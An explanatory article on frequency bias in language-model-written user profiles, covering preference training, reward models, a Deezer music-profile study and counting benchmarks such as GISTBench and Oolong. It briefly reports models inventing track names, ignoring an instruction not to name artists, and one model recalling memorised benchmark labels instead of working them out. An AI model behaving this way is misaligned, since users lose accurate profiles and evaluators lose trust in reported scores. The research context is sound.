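# Frequency bias in reward models and preference-trained summarisation

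## What does it mean to over- or under-weight a rare category?

A model that learns from or describes user data has a frequency bias when it gives something a person seldom does more importance than the data warrant, or gives a small but steady interest too little. This matters because language models can now condense a long record of behaviour into a few lines of prose, which can then affect what a service recommends.

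Suppose a user of a video site has 100 viewings: 60 of cooking programmes, 25 of football, 10 of travel and 5 of chess. One model writes that this person "enjoys cooking, football, travel and chess", which is true but suggests that chess matters to them about as much as cooking does. Another writes "loves cooking and follows football", which is also true but leaves out travel and chess. "Mostly cooking, a fair amount of football, some travel and the occasional chess video" is a few words longer but would inform a reader better than either.

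The user's *history* is the record of what one person did, such as the 100 viewings here, or plays, purchases or messages in other settings. A *category* is a group into which someone sorts the entries, such as a genre or a topic. A category's *share* is the fraction of events in the history that fall in it, so chess has a share of 0.05. A *profile* is a description of the user's interests that a model writes from the history. *SciNUP* (2025), a work on recommending scientific papers, defines a good profile as concise, fluent, understandable to people and useful for recommendation, but does not require it to be proportionate. *Profile weight* is the importance a profile gives a category. The profile occasionally states this as a number, but a reader usually has to infer it from the wording ("keen" or "occasional"), the order, or the space each category takes up.

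Over-weighting and under-weighting then come down to a ratio, profile weight divided by share. Above 1 the profile over-weights the category, and below 1 it under-weights it. Suppose a reader takes each description at face value and divides the weight equally among whatever it mentions:

| Category | Share | Weight if all four are equals | Ratio | Weight if only two appear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
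| Cooking | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Football | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Travel | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights add up to 1, so a profile cannot over-weight one category without under-weighting another. When chess and travel vanish from a profile, football gains some of the weight they lost. The ratio also makes rare categories stand out. In the flat profile, cooking loses 35 percentage points and chess gains only 20, but chess has a far more extreme ratio. This also makes the ratio for a rare category sensitive to small changes in the count. Replacing one cooking video with a chess video would lower the chess ratio from 5 to about 4.2.

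An older measure from recommender systems works almost the same way. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) defines a group's bias towards a category as the fraction of the group's selections that fall in it, divided by the category's fraction of the whole catalogue. Bias disparity is the relative change in that figure between what users chose and what the system recommended to them. The catalogue fraction cancels, so bias disparity equals output share divided by input share, minus one. On that scale chess scores +4 in the flat profile and −1 where it disappears. In the paper's film data, men's bias towards romance fell by roughly half, from 0.58 in their choices to 0.28 in the recommendations. The recommender was a simple nearest-neighbour method with no preference training, so this kind of distortion can arise without it.

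A category's share depends on choices made in computing it. One choice is how to count an item that belongs to several categories, such as a programme about street food in Naples, which is both cooking and travel. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of methods that match recommendations to a user's past mix of interests, reports that the most common solution is to split such an item equally among its genres. If 4 of the 10 travel viewings also carry a cooking label, cooking rises from 60 to 62 and travel drops from 10 to 8. The choice of unit matters more. If the 5 chess videos are two-hour tournament broadcasts and the 60 cooking videos are ten-minute clips, the user has spent ten hours on each, so the flat profile is correct to weight them equally when shares are measured by time.

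The survey traces the idea of calibration to a 2018 paper by Steck. In its example, someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. It is debatable whether a written profile should follow the same rule, partly because old viewings may no longer reflect what the person likes. But over- and under-weighting can only be judged against a baseline, and a category's share of the viewing history is the obvious one.

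Checking only whether a profile mentions the right interests will miss most of this. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *GISTBench*, tested eleven language models on extracting interests from interaction histories, with a precision score that penalises invented interests and a recall score that rewards coverage of real ones. The flat profile would do well on both, provided five viewings count as enough evidence for chess. The two-item profile would lose marks for coverage. Neither score would register that chess sits level with cooking. (An invented interest is a different fault in any case: its share is zero, and the ratio has no value.)

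Errors can also enter a profile before the model starts writing it. *CLEAR* (2026), which builds interest profiles from activity, selects history to favour a spread of topics rather than by recency alone, and groups related events before passing them to the language model. This helps it find a rare interest such as chess. But unless the system also passes on the number of events in each group, the model can't tell 5 viewings from 60.

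### How preference training works

Bad counting or poorly selected input could lead a model to over- or under-weight a rare category. Training models to write what people prefer is another possible cause.

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes after that and uses paired comparisons, in which a judge reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one.

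The usual starting point for summaries is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used 64,832 human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the smaller of the two preference-trained models to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning. Few studies of frequency compare models with and without preference training, as this one does. However, its labellers rated overall quality, coverage, accuracy and coherence, but did not rate whether a summary gave each part of a post the same share of space as the original.

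A comparison has a winner and a loser, whereas the training needs a graded signal. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every output a score r and makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

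A reward model is trained to produce such scores. Developers typically take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model so that preferred outputs score higher. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

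Suppose a rater sees the two profiles of the video user and picks the flat one, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The data show which profile won but not why, and the formula has no term for a category's share of the history. A reward model could learn that chess should get a twelfth of the weight of cooking only from many choices by raters who considered the proportions, which they could not do without seeing the history.

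Next comes the model that developers actually want to improve, the *policy*. It writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Pushed too hard, the policy drifts into text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore keep a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and charge the policy for moving away from it. For a prompt x and an output y, the policy earns

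r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the output, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same output, and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name *KL penalty*. With β at 0.1, an output that the policy has made ten times as probable as before costs 0.23 points of reward. With β at 1 it costs 2.3. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps outputs close to the sort the reward model saw in training.

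Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The policy that does best under this objective has a known form,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Two outputs for the same prompt share the last term, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry gap, and what remains contains nothing but the probabilities of the two models. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts those probabilities where the scores used to stand and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. Lambert describes it as solving the same problem with no intermediate reward model and no reinforcement-learning optimiser.

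Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that DPO leaves no separate reward model to inspect, which makes bias harder to study. The reward exists only as a ratio between two models' probabilities, so an outsider who wants to know how a DPO-trained model values a mention of chess needs access to both models.

### Three kinds of frequency

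"Rare" can mean different things at different points in this process. Bell-ringing is the main interest of someone who gives it 60 of 100 viewings, but perhaps hardly anyone else on the site shares it, and the word appears far less often in ordinary text than "football" does.

The share, as defined above, is how often one user does something. It is the quantity that matters when we ask how a written profile goes wrong, whether language models can count the entries in a history, whether weights should follow behaviour at all, and how to check a profile. What a trained summariser keeps or drops is a similar question, but about the passages of a document instead of a person's viewings.

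*Preference support* is the amount of training data that comes from people with a given pattern of preferences, as distinct from the number of users who share that pattern. It is relevant to why reward models learn common tastes better than rare ones. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *PAFO* that, on one benchmark, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model correctly predicted 87.88% of majority users' choices but only 56.67% of minority users' choices, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They compared only reward models trained on preferences, so the gap describes the result of such training but doesn't show what the training changed in a language model. The number of people who hold each opinion also matters when a model summarises the opinions of many people. In recommendation, a category's overall popularity is mixed with its share of a user's own viewing, because a system may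 favour what is popular with everyone over what that user watches.

A third matter is how common a word or item is in training text. This can enter through the reward model or the reference model, so it is relevant to how optimisation against a reward enlarges differences. Christian and colleagues had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions about the greatest, best and worst thing ever. More common English words scored higher in eight of the models for "greatest", ten for "best" and seven for "worst". But pleasant words are common, and when the researchers controlled for sentiment, the counts fell to five for "greatest" and two for "best", and rose to eight for "worst". Much of the effect on the two positive questions may therefore have come from the models scoring pleasant words higher. The researchers suspect that the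 frequency effect carries over from pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction, but they examined finished reward models and could not observe this directly.

A text with a low probability does not automatically lose a comparison. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with words ranging from common to very rare. Rare words made sentences much less probable, yet one 70-billion-parameter model still favoured the grammatical sentence 74.5% of the time with the rarest words, against 75.9% with the most common. This offers limited reassurance about profiles, because the experiment varied word rarity and not the stage of training. Also, both sentences in a pair were about equally rare, whereas a profile that mentions bell-ringing is compared with one that leaves it out.

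*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses "frequency bias" in another sense, to mean a model's tendency to repeat the most common action in its context even when that action earns a low reward.

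## What do the distortions look like in a written user profile?

In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) showed 64 Deezer employees their own profiles to find out whether the profiles misrepresented them. Most of the researchers also work at Deezer, a music-streaming company.

The researchers took each participant's listening for the year from April 2024, counting only plays longer than 30 seconds. For windows of 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, they picked the most-played tracks by the person's most-played artists and kept 15 artist-track pairs. Each pair came with a play count, a release year, a country of origin and genre labels. Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote a paragraph from every list. The researchers asked the models for a short summary of the person's musical taste and told them not to focus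 on track and artist names, but did not ask for proportions.

That made 12 profiles per person. The researchers shuffled in five decoys written for other people and asked participants how well each description matched their taste, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Some people rate everything generously, so the researchers subtracted each participant's median decoy rating from their ratings of the real profiles. For example, a real profile rated 6 by someone whose median decoy rating was 2 would score 4.

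Participants generally rated their own profiles above the decoys. Scores varied little with the length of the window but more with the choice of model, and Llama's profiles scored highest. Llama's profiles were also the longest, averaging 638 characters against 396 for Gemini's. They often named artists despite the instruction not to, and some participants liked seeing the names. A high rating may therefore reflect familiar names as much as a balanced account.

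### Who recognised themselves

Deezer scores how widely each listener's songs are scattered, based on which tracks tend to appear together in playlists and collections. Specialists, whose listening is concentrated, rated their profiles higher than generalists did. The researchers suggest that 15 tracks can cover a narrow taste but may be too few for a broad one. Older participants and people who listened to older songs also gave higher ratings. A preference for popular tracks had no clear relation to the ratings.

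Ratings also varied with genre, and profiles built from lists with more rap got lower ratings with all three models. This could happen without any bias in the models, because people who play a lot of one genre may differ from other listeners in ways that affect their ratings. Metal fans, for example, may be easy to describe.

To deal with this, the researchers used doubly robust estimation. For each genre, they compared the profiles whose lists had more of it than the median with the rest. One statistical model predicted the rating from the listener's long-term genre mix, the genres in the list, the listener's age and the specialist score. Another used the same variables to predict how likely a list was to be in the above-median group. The method combines the two and gives a consistent estimate if either is correctly specified. After this adjustment, rap still lowered ratings and metal still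 raised them, whichever model had written the profile.

A low rating doesn't show that a language model gave rap the wrong weight. The profile may have given rap too much or too little space, but it may also have described rap badly, or the genre labels may have been poor. The researchers could not separate the quality of the labels from the behaviour of the models. They found that more Belgian or world music lowered the ratings of Llama's profiles but left those of the other two models largely unaffected. All three models had the same labels, so the models probably account for part of the pattern.

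The researchers also tested whether the profiles people liked were useful for recommendation. They trained a small model to match profiles to track descriptions, then mixed ten tracks a person had played with 1,000 they had not, and measured how well the model ranked the ten. Profiles with higher ratings did slightly better when Llama or Gemini had written them, but DeepSeek's profiles did not consistently show even this weak link. People who listened to popular tracks got better recommendations, although they did not rate their profiles higher. A company that tuned its profiles only for recommendation could therefore end up with descriptions that users don't recognise. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user and another for the recommender.

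The study has several limitations. It had only 64 participants, all of whom worked for a music company. Each participant gave 12 of the 768 ratings of real profiles, which is much weaker evidence than 768 ratings from different people. The models received only 15 artist-track pairs, so the ratings partly measure how well those pairs represented the whole listening history. The researchers also did not compare a genre's weight in a profile with its share of plays.

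The study does not test whether preference training caused any of these distortions. It compares three finished models from different companies, which differ in size, training data and much else. To isolate the effect, someone would have to give the same lists to one model before and after its preference training.

### What participants complained about

The comments come closer to showing frequency bias than the ratings do. One participant wrote that "20% of times" the profiles had picked out genres the participant did not care about, each of which matched a single track or artist with many plays. The examples were "4 Kampé", a zouk love song, and Daft Punk, which the profiles had turned into an interest in electro. The participant was also sad that the profiles did not mention carioca funk or Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom played, "mainly because I don't know how to find good tracks".

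By share of plays, neither complaint is a clear case of misweighting. A song played many times does have a large share, and the mistake is to infer a taste for zouk from that one song. Carioca funk did have a small share. The person wanted a profile of what they love, but the record only shows what they played. The omission could still do harm, because a recommender that relied on this profile would have no basis for suggesting the carioca funk that the person can't find alone.

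Another participant said they usually listened to a lot of reggae, but the descriptions didn't mention any. If that is right, reggae had a large share of their listening and zero weight in the profile. The participant suspected that the sample period was too short, but the way the researchers picked tracks could have the same effect. If someone plays 50 reggae artists four times each and 15 other artists ten times each, reggae has 200 of the 350 plays, or 57%, yet no reggae artist makes the top 15. A model given only that list could not write a proportionate profile. This would also help explain why generalists were less satisfied.

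Other complaints were about factual errors. One participant found invented track names and songs credited to the wrong artist, more often in the longer descriptions. Another said a misfiled artist had led to a wrong account of their taste.

Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, got similar responses from 47 Spotify podcast listeners, whose profiles GPT-4.1 had written from three months of listening. Most agreed that their profile was a reasonable high-level summary, but they were more divided on whether it captured their deeper interests. Some found the range of topics too narrow, often because recent listening had shaped it. This need not conflict with the Deezer result, where a longer window barely helped, because Deezer's researchers gave the models 15 tracks whatever the window. In the podcast study, an AI judge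 agreed with listeners' own verdicts on recommendations 59% of the time when it used profiles based on 20 episodes, compared with 51% for profiles based on 5. This study also used a finished model, so it has no bearing on preference training.

Ordinary listeners can now make this kind of complaint to Spotify itself. The company announced a test version of a visible Taste Profile, where people can flag an inaccurate description and ask for more or less of something. By September 2026 it was open to eligible Premium subscribers, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). Spotify also lets people exclude single tracks from the profile, and gives sleep sounds, children's favourites and one-off listens as examples.

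### One listener's 98 plays

The Deezer researchers published one complete prompt, the three profiles that the models wrote from it, and the listener's ratings of those profiles, so readers can check the wording against the play counts. The prompt covers 15 tracks from a 90-day window, with 98 plays in total. "This is a Mood" by Franc Moody, a British electronic act, has the most plays, with 19. Bad Bunny's "CAFé CON RON" follows with 11, and the two least-played tracks have 2 each.

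Every track has at most one main genre, and most also have secondary ones. Six tracks have a Latin label, such as Latin pop or Latin trap, among their secondary genres, but "Latin" is never a main genre. The table counts the tracks by main genre, then again with those six in their own category.

| Category | Plays by main genre | Plays with Latin separate | Tracks by main genre |
|---|---|---|---|
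| Electronic | 31 (32%) | 31 (32%) | 3 |
| Pop | 20 (20%) | 2 (2%) | 3 |
| No label | 18 (18%) | 18 (18%) | 4 |
| Rap | 11 (11%) | 0 | 1 |
| World | 10 (10%) | 0 | 2 |
| Rock | 5 (5%) | 0 | 1 |
| Soul | 3 (3%) | 3 (3%) | 1 |
| Latin | no such category | 44 (45%) | no such category |

By main genre, this user is an electronic listener who also plays a fair amount of pop. If Latin music is a separate category, it becomes the largest at 45%, pop nearly vanishes, and rap and rock disappear because the only track in each is Latin. Counting tracks instead of plays makes electronic and pop equal. Counting every track with "pop" anywhere in its labels, including synthpop and Latin pop, gives pop 66 of the 98 plays.

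None of these counts is wrong, and genre databases disagree at least as much. Epure, Khlif and Hennequin (2019), in *Leveraging Knowledge Bases And Parallel Annotations For Music Genre Translation*, combined four of them, one with 12,443 genres and another with 296. In a fifth collection, MuMu, blues rock is a kind of rock but not a kind of blues. *Audio Based Disambiguation Of Music Genre Tags* (2018) reports that the same name can also have different meanings: "electronic" covers all electronic music in the Discogs database, but in MuMu it is a branch of progressive, which is a branch of rock. Matching the two by name would therefore classify dance music as rock.

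The verdict on each profile depends on which count we use. These are the phrases that the models chose:

| Music in the list | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic (31 plays) | "strong preference" | "strong preference" | "a blend of electronic and pop elements" |
| Latin (44) | "elements of Latin influence" | "significant interest" | "strong appreciation for global influences", chiefly Latin American and Caribbean |
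| Rap (11, all Latin) | "rap and rock" | "Latin hip hop" | no genre, but names Bad Bunny |
| Rock (5, all Latin) | "rap and rock" | "occasional soul and rock influences" | absent |
| Soul (3) | absent | "occasional soul and rock influences" | absent |
| Sleep and relaxation (about 16) | absent | "relaxation or background ambiance" | "calming and atmospheric soundscapes" |
| Listener's rating | 4 | 7 | 4 |

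DeepSeek's profile lists electronic, pop, then rap and rock, which matches the order of their shares by main genre. Counted that way, its main fault is the phrase "their tastes include rap and rock", which gives equal weight to 11 rap plays and 5 rock plays. The plays in each of these two genres come from a single track, and the rock track is by the Mexican act Sin Bandera, with Latin pop as its secondary genre. A reader would probably imagine someone quite different. The profile looks much worse if Latin music is counted as a separate genre, because it describes 45% of the plays as an influence on the person's pop. It also leaves out all 18 plays without a genre label, more than rap and rock have together.

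Gemini's profile lists Latin music as a separate interest and includes rap in it, as Latin hip hop. It still ranks electronic first, which is correct if plays are counted by main genre but wrong if Latin is counted separately. "Some mainstream pop" is harder to assess because it could mean the 20 plays with pop as their main genre or the 2 that remain without the Latin tracks. Relaxation comes last, after soul and rock, although "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)" alone has as many plays as soul and rock combined. Adding "Big Zen" and "396 Hz Dissolve Negativity" brings relaxation to about twice that number.

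Llama's profile gives Latin music the most space and returns to it in the closing sentence, which fits its 45% share. But it names Bad Bunny, Shakira and Daddy Yankee, who have 26 plays between them, and leaves out Franc Moody, the most-played artist on the list. It also cites an instrumental cover of "Feel So Close" as calming music. That track's genre labels include electronic dance music and nu-disco, so the profile seems to put its 9 plays in the wrong category.

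The listener rated Gemini's profile highest, but one person's rating isn't enough to establish that its handling of Latin music was the reason. Gemini's profile was also the only one of the three that named no artists or tracks, and Llama's profiles did best across all participants.

The 98 plays are only a sample of what this person played in those 90 days, and the shares in the full history could be different. The table therefore shows only whether each model was faithful to its input.

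As with the *GISTBench* scores, checking whether each statement is true would miss most of these faults, since the listener did play rap and rock. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory of its users were directly grounded in what those users had said, but that figure has the same limit. So do the ratings in Google's survey for *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), where video viewers judged one label at a time.

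### How much is "occasional"?

To judge weight, a reader has to turn words back into quantities. Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011), in *Sometimes, often, and always*, asked German students what number out of 100 best matched each of 11 expressions of frequency, in questions about their workload. These are the average answers of 85 students for some of them, in translation:

| Expression | Average, out of 100 | Standard deviation |
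|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 8 | 5 |
| Infrequently | 19 | 6 |
| Occasionally | 29 | 12 |
| Sometimes | 33 | 11 |
| Often | 70 | 13 |
| Most of the time | 75 | 9 |

Soul and rock have 8 of the 98 plays. A reader who took Gemini's "occasional" to mean 29 in 100 would give them about three and a half times their share. For the viewer with 5 chess videos in 100, the same reading of "the occasional chess video" would over-weight chess nearly sixfold. The expression that fits 8% is "almost never", but nobody would describe a person's taste that way. Readers surely interpret these words differently for music than for workload, but the words still give them little guidance. The implied shares also don't have to add up to 100%, since four "occasional" interests at 29% each would come to 116% of a history.

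The spread matters as well as the average. With a standard deviation of 12, one student's "occasionally" could easily mean 17 and another's 41. Some of this variation follows people's habits. *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* describes British research in which people reported how much television they watched, first in words such as "a little" or "quite a bit" and then in hours. Social classes that watched more television meant more hours by the same words. Heavy and light listeners could likewise interpret the same profile as describing different amounts of listening.

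The model that writes the profile may also use quantity words differently from people. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models and human linguistic cognition* (2025) compared the proportions for which people and models use "a few", "some", "many" and "most". People use them in roughly that order, from small proportions to large. Models that reason before answering came close to the human order, but ordinary instruction-following models did not, with one exception in English. The study again tested finished systems, so it doesn't show whether preference training or something else disturbed the order.

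A profile could avoid much of this distortion by giving numbers, such as "about a third electronic, nearly half Latin", if the model can count the plays.

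## Can language models count what is in a user's history?

To state a category's share, a model must sort every entry in a user's history into a category and then count the entries in each. A mistake in either step can make the model over-weight a category or omit it, even if training never taught the model to prefer one kind of profile. Two benchmarks help to show how often this happens. GISTBench tests whether models can find the interests supported by enough evidence, and Oolong tests whether they can tally a long list. Both tested models that had already been trained, so neither shows whether preference training made counting better or worse.

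### Finding interests with enough evidence

Fostiropoulos and colleagues at Meta built GISTBench mainly on synthetic users of a short-video platform. They pooled 30 days of activity from groups of at least ten people with similar interests, shuffled it, and drew each synthetic user's history from the pool. Each entry briefly describes a video and records what the user did. A like or a share is an explicit positive signal, a long watch is an implicit positive signal, and a skip is a negative one.

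The model reads up to 100 entries at a time and lists interests, each described in two to five words, citing the entries that support each one. A separate judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, removes citations that have little to do with the interest. The interest passes if the remaining citations include two explicit positive signals, three implicit ones, or one explicit and two implicit. More than three skips or two dislikes disqualify it. The first model's prompt includes these thresholds.

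In the researchers' worked example, a model named "NBA Basketball Highlights" as an interest and cited four videos. The user had liked one, shared one and watched the other two at length, so the interest passed. "Italian Cooking Recipes" also had four citations, but the user had watched two and skipped two, so it failed.

The researchers then sort the interests into 325 categories, so that five basketball interests do not count five times, and calculate three scores for each user:

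- **Precision** is the fraction of a model's interests that passed, averaged over the categories it named.
- **Recall** adds up the same fractions but divides by the number of categories in which any tested model had an interest pass.
- **Specificity** measures whether an interest is distinctive. The judge sees the interest and 50 videos, up to five of which the model had cited, and tries to pick out the cited ones. It found three of the four basketball videos, for a score of 0.75. Only categories with at least one passing interest count.

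Suppose a model names ten categories. Every interest passes in eight of them, and no interest passes in the other two. If all the models together found 16 valid categories, this model's precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/16.

These are the median percentages for six of the eleven models. KuaiRec is a public dataset of short-video viewing.

| Model | Precision, synthetic | Precision, KuaiRec | Recall, synthetic | Recall, KuaiRec |
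|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1 | 79.7 | 60.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 43.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6 | 84.2 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 50.0 | 12.9 | 21.8 |

Precision exceeded recall for all eleven models on both datasets. Most interests DeepSeek-R1 named were real, but it missed more than half of those it could have found. The researchers conclude that models leave out real interests more than they add false ones.

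The scoring method makes this result likely, though. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so precision is higher than recall whenever a model names fewer categories than all the models found together. The size of the gap is more informative. Judging by its scores, DeepSeek-R1 typically named about half as many categories as all the models found together on the synthetic data, and about a third as many on KuaiRec.

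Models seem to miss rare interests in particular. In a separate analysis of seven open-weight models, which covered 91,099 valid pairs of a user and a category, exactly one model found the category in 41.4% of pairs, and all seven found it in 1.3%. The researchers describe the categories that only one model found as disproportionately rare. Whether a rare interest gets into a profile may therefore depend a good deal on which model writes the profile. Counting all users together, each of the eight open-weight models in the main test named interests in at least 317 of the 325 categories, so the models don't lack the vocabulary.

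### Is this a counting problem?

The researchers call evidence counting the main bottleneck. Among the interests that failed, 92% to 99% had too few explicit positive signals, depending on the model, and 74% to 97% had too few implicit ones. At most 23% had too many negative signals. But GISTBench never requires a model to report a count. An interest can fail because the model miscounted, cited irrelevant videos, overlooked relevant ones or ignored the threshold.

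The procedure is also harder on rare interests. The synthetic users have nearly 5,000 entries each on average, which the models read in batches of 100. An interest with a 1% share would have about 50 entries in total but only one in a typical batch, so a model that followed the instructions would usually leave it out. Larger batches did help. When the researchers raised the batch size for GPT-OSS-120B from 50 to 200, precision rose from 74.4% to 88.9% and recall from 86.0% to 96.8%. (Recall depends on which results are in the comparison, so these figures can't be set against the table.)

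The judge's mistakes also matter more for rare interests. If it wrongly removed one good citation in ten, an interest with exactly three long watches would pass 73% of the time, while an interest with ten would almost always pass. Some mistakes are likely, because relevance is often debatable. When four people labelled 1,000 citations as relevant or not, all four agreed on 77% of them.

The researchers checked the scores against a survey in which 593 real users had stated their interests. They ranked eight models by how well their output matched the survey, then by a combination of the benchmark's scores. The two rankings had a correlation of ρ = 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. This is fair agreement, but a correlation across only eight models has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

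A threshold tests whether an interest is real but doesn't test whether it is given the right weight. Three long watches are enough in a history of 50 entries, where they make up 6%, and in a history of 5,000, where they make up 0.06%. The researchers suggest using the scores as a reward for training. A model trained that way would probably miss fewer minor interests, but it would not be rewarded for describing them as minor.

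### Adding up a long list

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested addition more directly. In the synthetic half of the benchmark, a model reads a long list of short texts, such as phone messages, headlines or app reviews, each with a date and a user ID. It must label each text, for example as spam or not spam, and then answer a question about the whole list. The question may be which label is most common, how many entries have it, what one user's entries look like, or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. A model needs to do much the same to write a proportionate profile from a raw history.

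Scores fell steeply as the lists grew:

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

At about 50 tokens per entry, 8K tokens hold roughly 150 entries and 128K hold roughly 2,500. The best models can therefore handle a few weeks of viewing fairly well, but not a year of heavy listening.

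A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 64% at 128K tokens when it read the list directly, according to *LongHarness Bench* (2026). The test had only 50 questions, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and the score isn't clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro's. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still describes the synthetic half of Oolong as a benchmark frontier models have not saturated.

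Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether labelling the entries or adding them up caused more of the difficulty. They gave four models the correct label for every entry, so the models only had to find the relevant entries and add them up. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists. Adding up was therefore the main difficulty. However, the researchers had chosen easy texts with at most ten labels, and had removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong. Sorting videos into hundreds of categories would probably cause more errors.

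Models can score low on Oolong by failing to answer as well as by adding wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of the outputs the researchers examined, often because it used up its token limit while labelling entries one by one. At 256K tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Training may well affect how readily a model gives up, so Oolong measures more than arithmetic.

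The scoring of numerical answers is also stricter than necessary for building a profile. An answer scores 0.75 to the power of its error, so being off by one scores 0.75 and being off by ten scores 0.06, whatever the true total. Counting 1,990 plays instead of 2,000 would make no difference to a profile, but counting 15 chess videos instead of 5 would triple the weight of chess.

The scores also don't show whether models tend to count rare labels too high or too low. Oolong's random baseline answers "how many" questions by dividing the entries equally among the labels, as the flat profile does with interests. A model that failed to count and made a similar guess instead would over-weight every rare category, but the benchmark doesn't show that models do this.

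### Letting code do the counting

One remedy is to let the model write code, since a program can add up a list without error. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) describes a version of Oolong that works this way. The list is in a file, and the model explores it with standard command-line tools that search for words, sort lines and count duplicates. A question typically takes 3 to 14 commands.

If every line already includes a genre, a short command gives the exact totals. Without genres, a search for "cooking" will miss a line such as "Carbonara in ten minutes", so a language model needs to label the lines first. It can do this a few lines at a time, and a program can then count the labels.

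Several groups have compared these approaches on Oolong. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code that could send pieces of the list to another model. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) gave the pieces to separate agents, each with its own tools. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) built a coding agent that labels each entry in a separate call, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code. The lists differ between studies, so figures are comparable only within a row.

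| Study | Model | List length in tokens | Reads the list directly | Coding agent or code alone | Labels pieces separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 131K | 44 | 36 | 56–58 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | 131K | 36 | 43.5 | 48 |
| Lumer and Paul | GPT-5 | 1K–4M | 59 | 72 | 81 |
| Ehrlich and Blackman | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8K–1M | about 46 | 70 | 75 |

Labelling the pieces separately gave the best result every time. Code alone had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-5's score in the first row, although with 50 questions that drop could be chance. Lumer and Paul got 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same system. *LongHarness Bench* found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 64% to between 70% and 86% with various agent tools, the best of which cost about 22 cents a question.

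Ehrlich and Blackman's figures call for some caution because they were testing their own company's product. They also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the public dataset and recalled the right labels instead of working them out. They removed those cases from the two agents' results, but couldn't check the model on its own because they had no reasoning traces for it.

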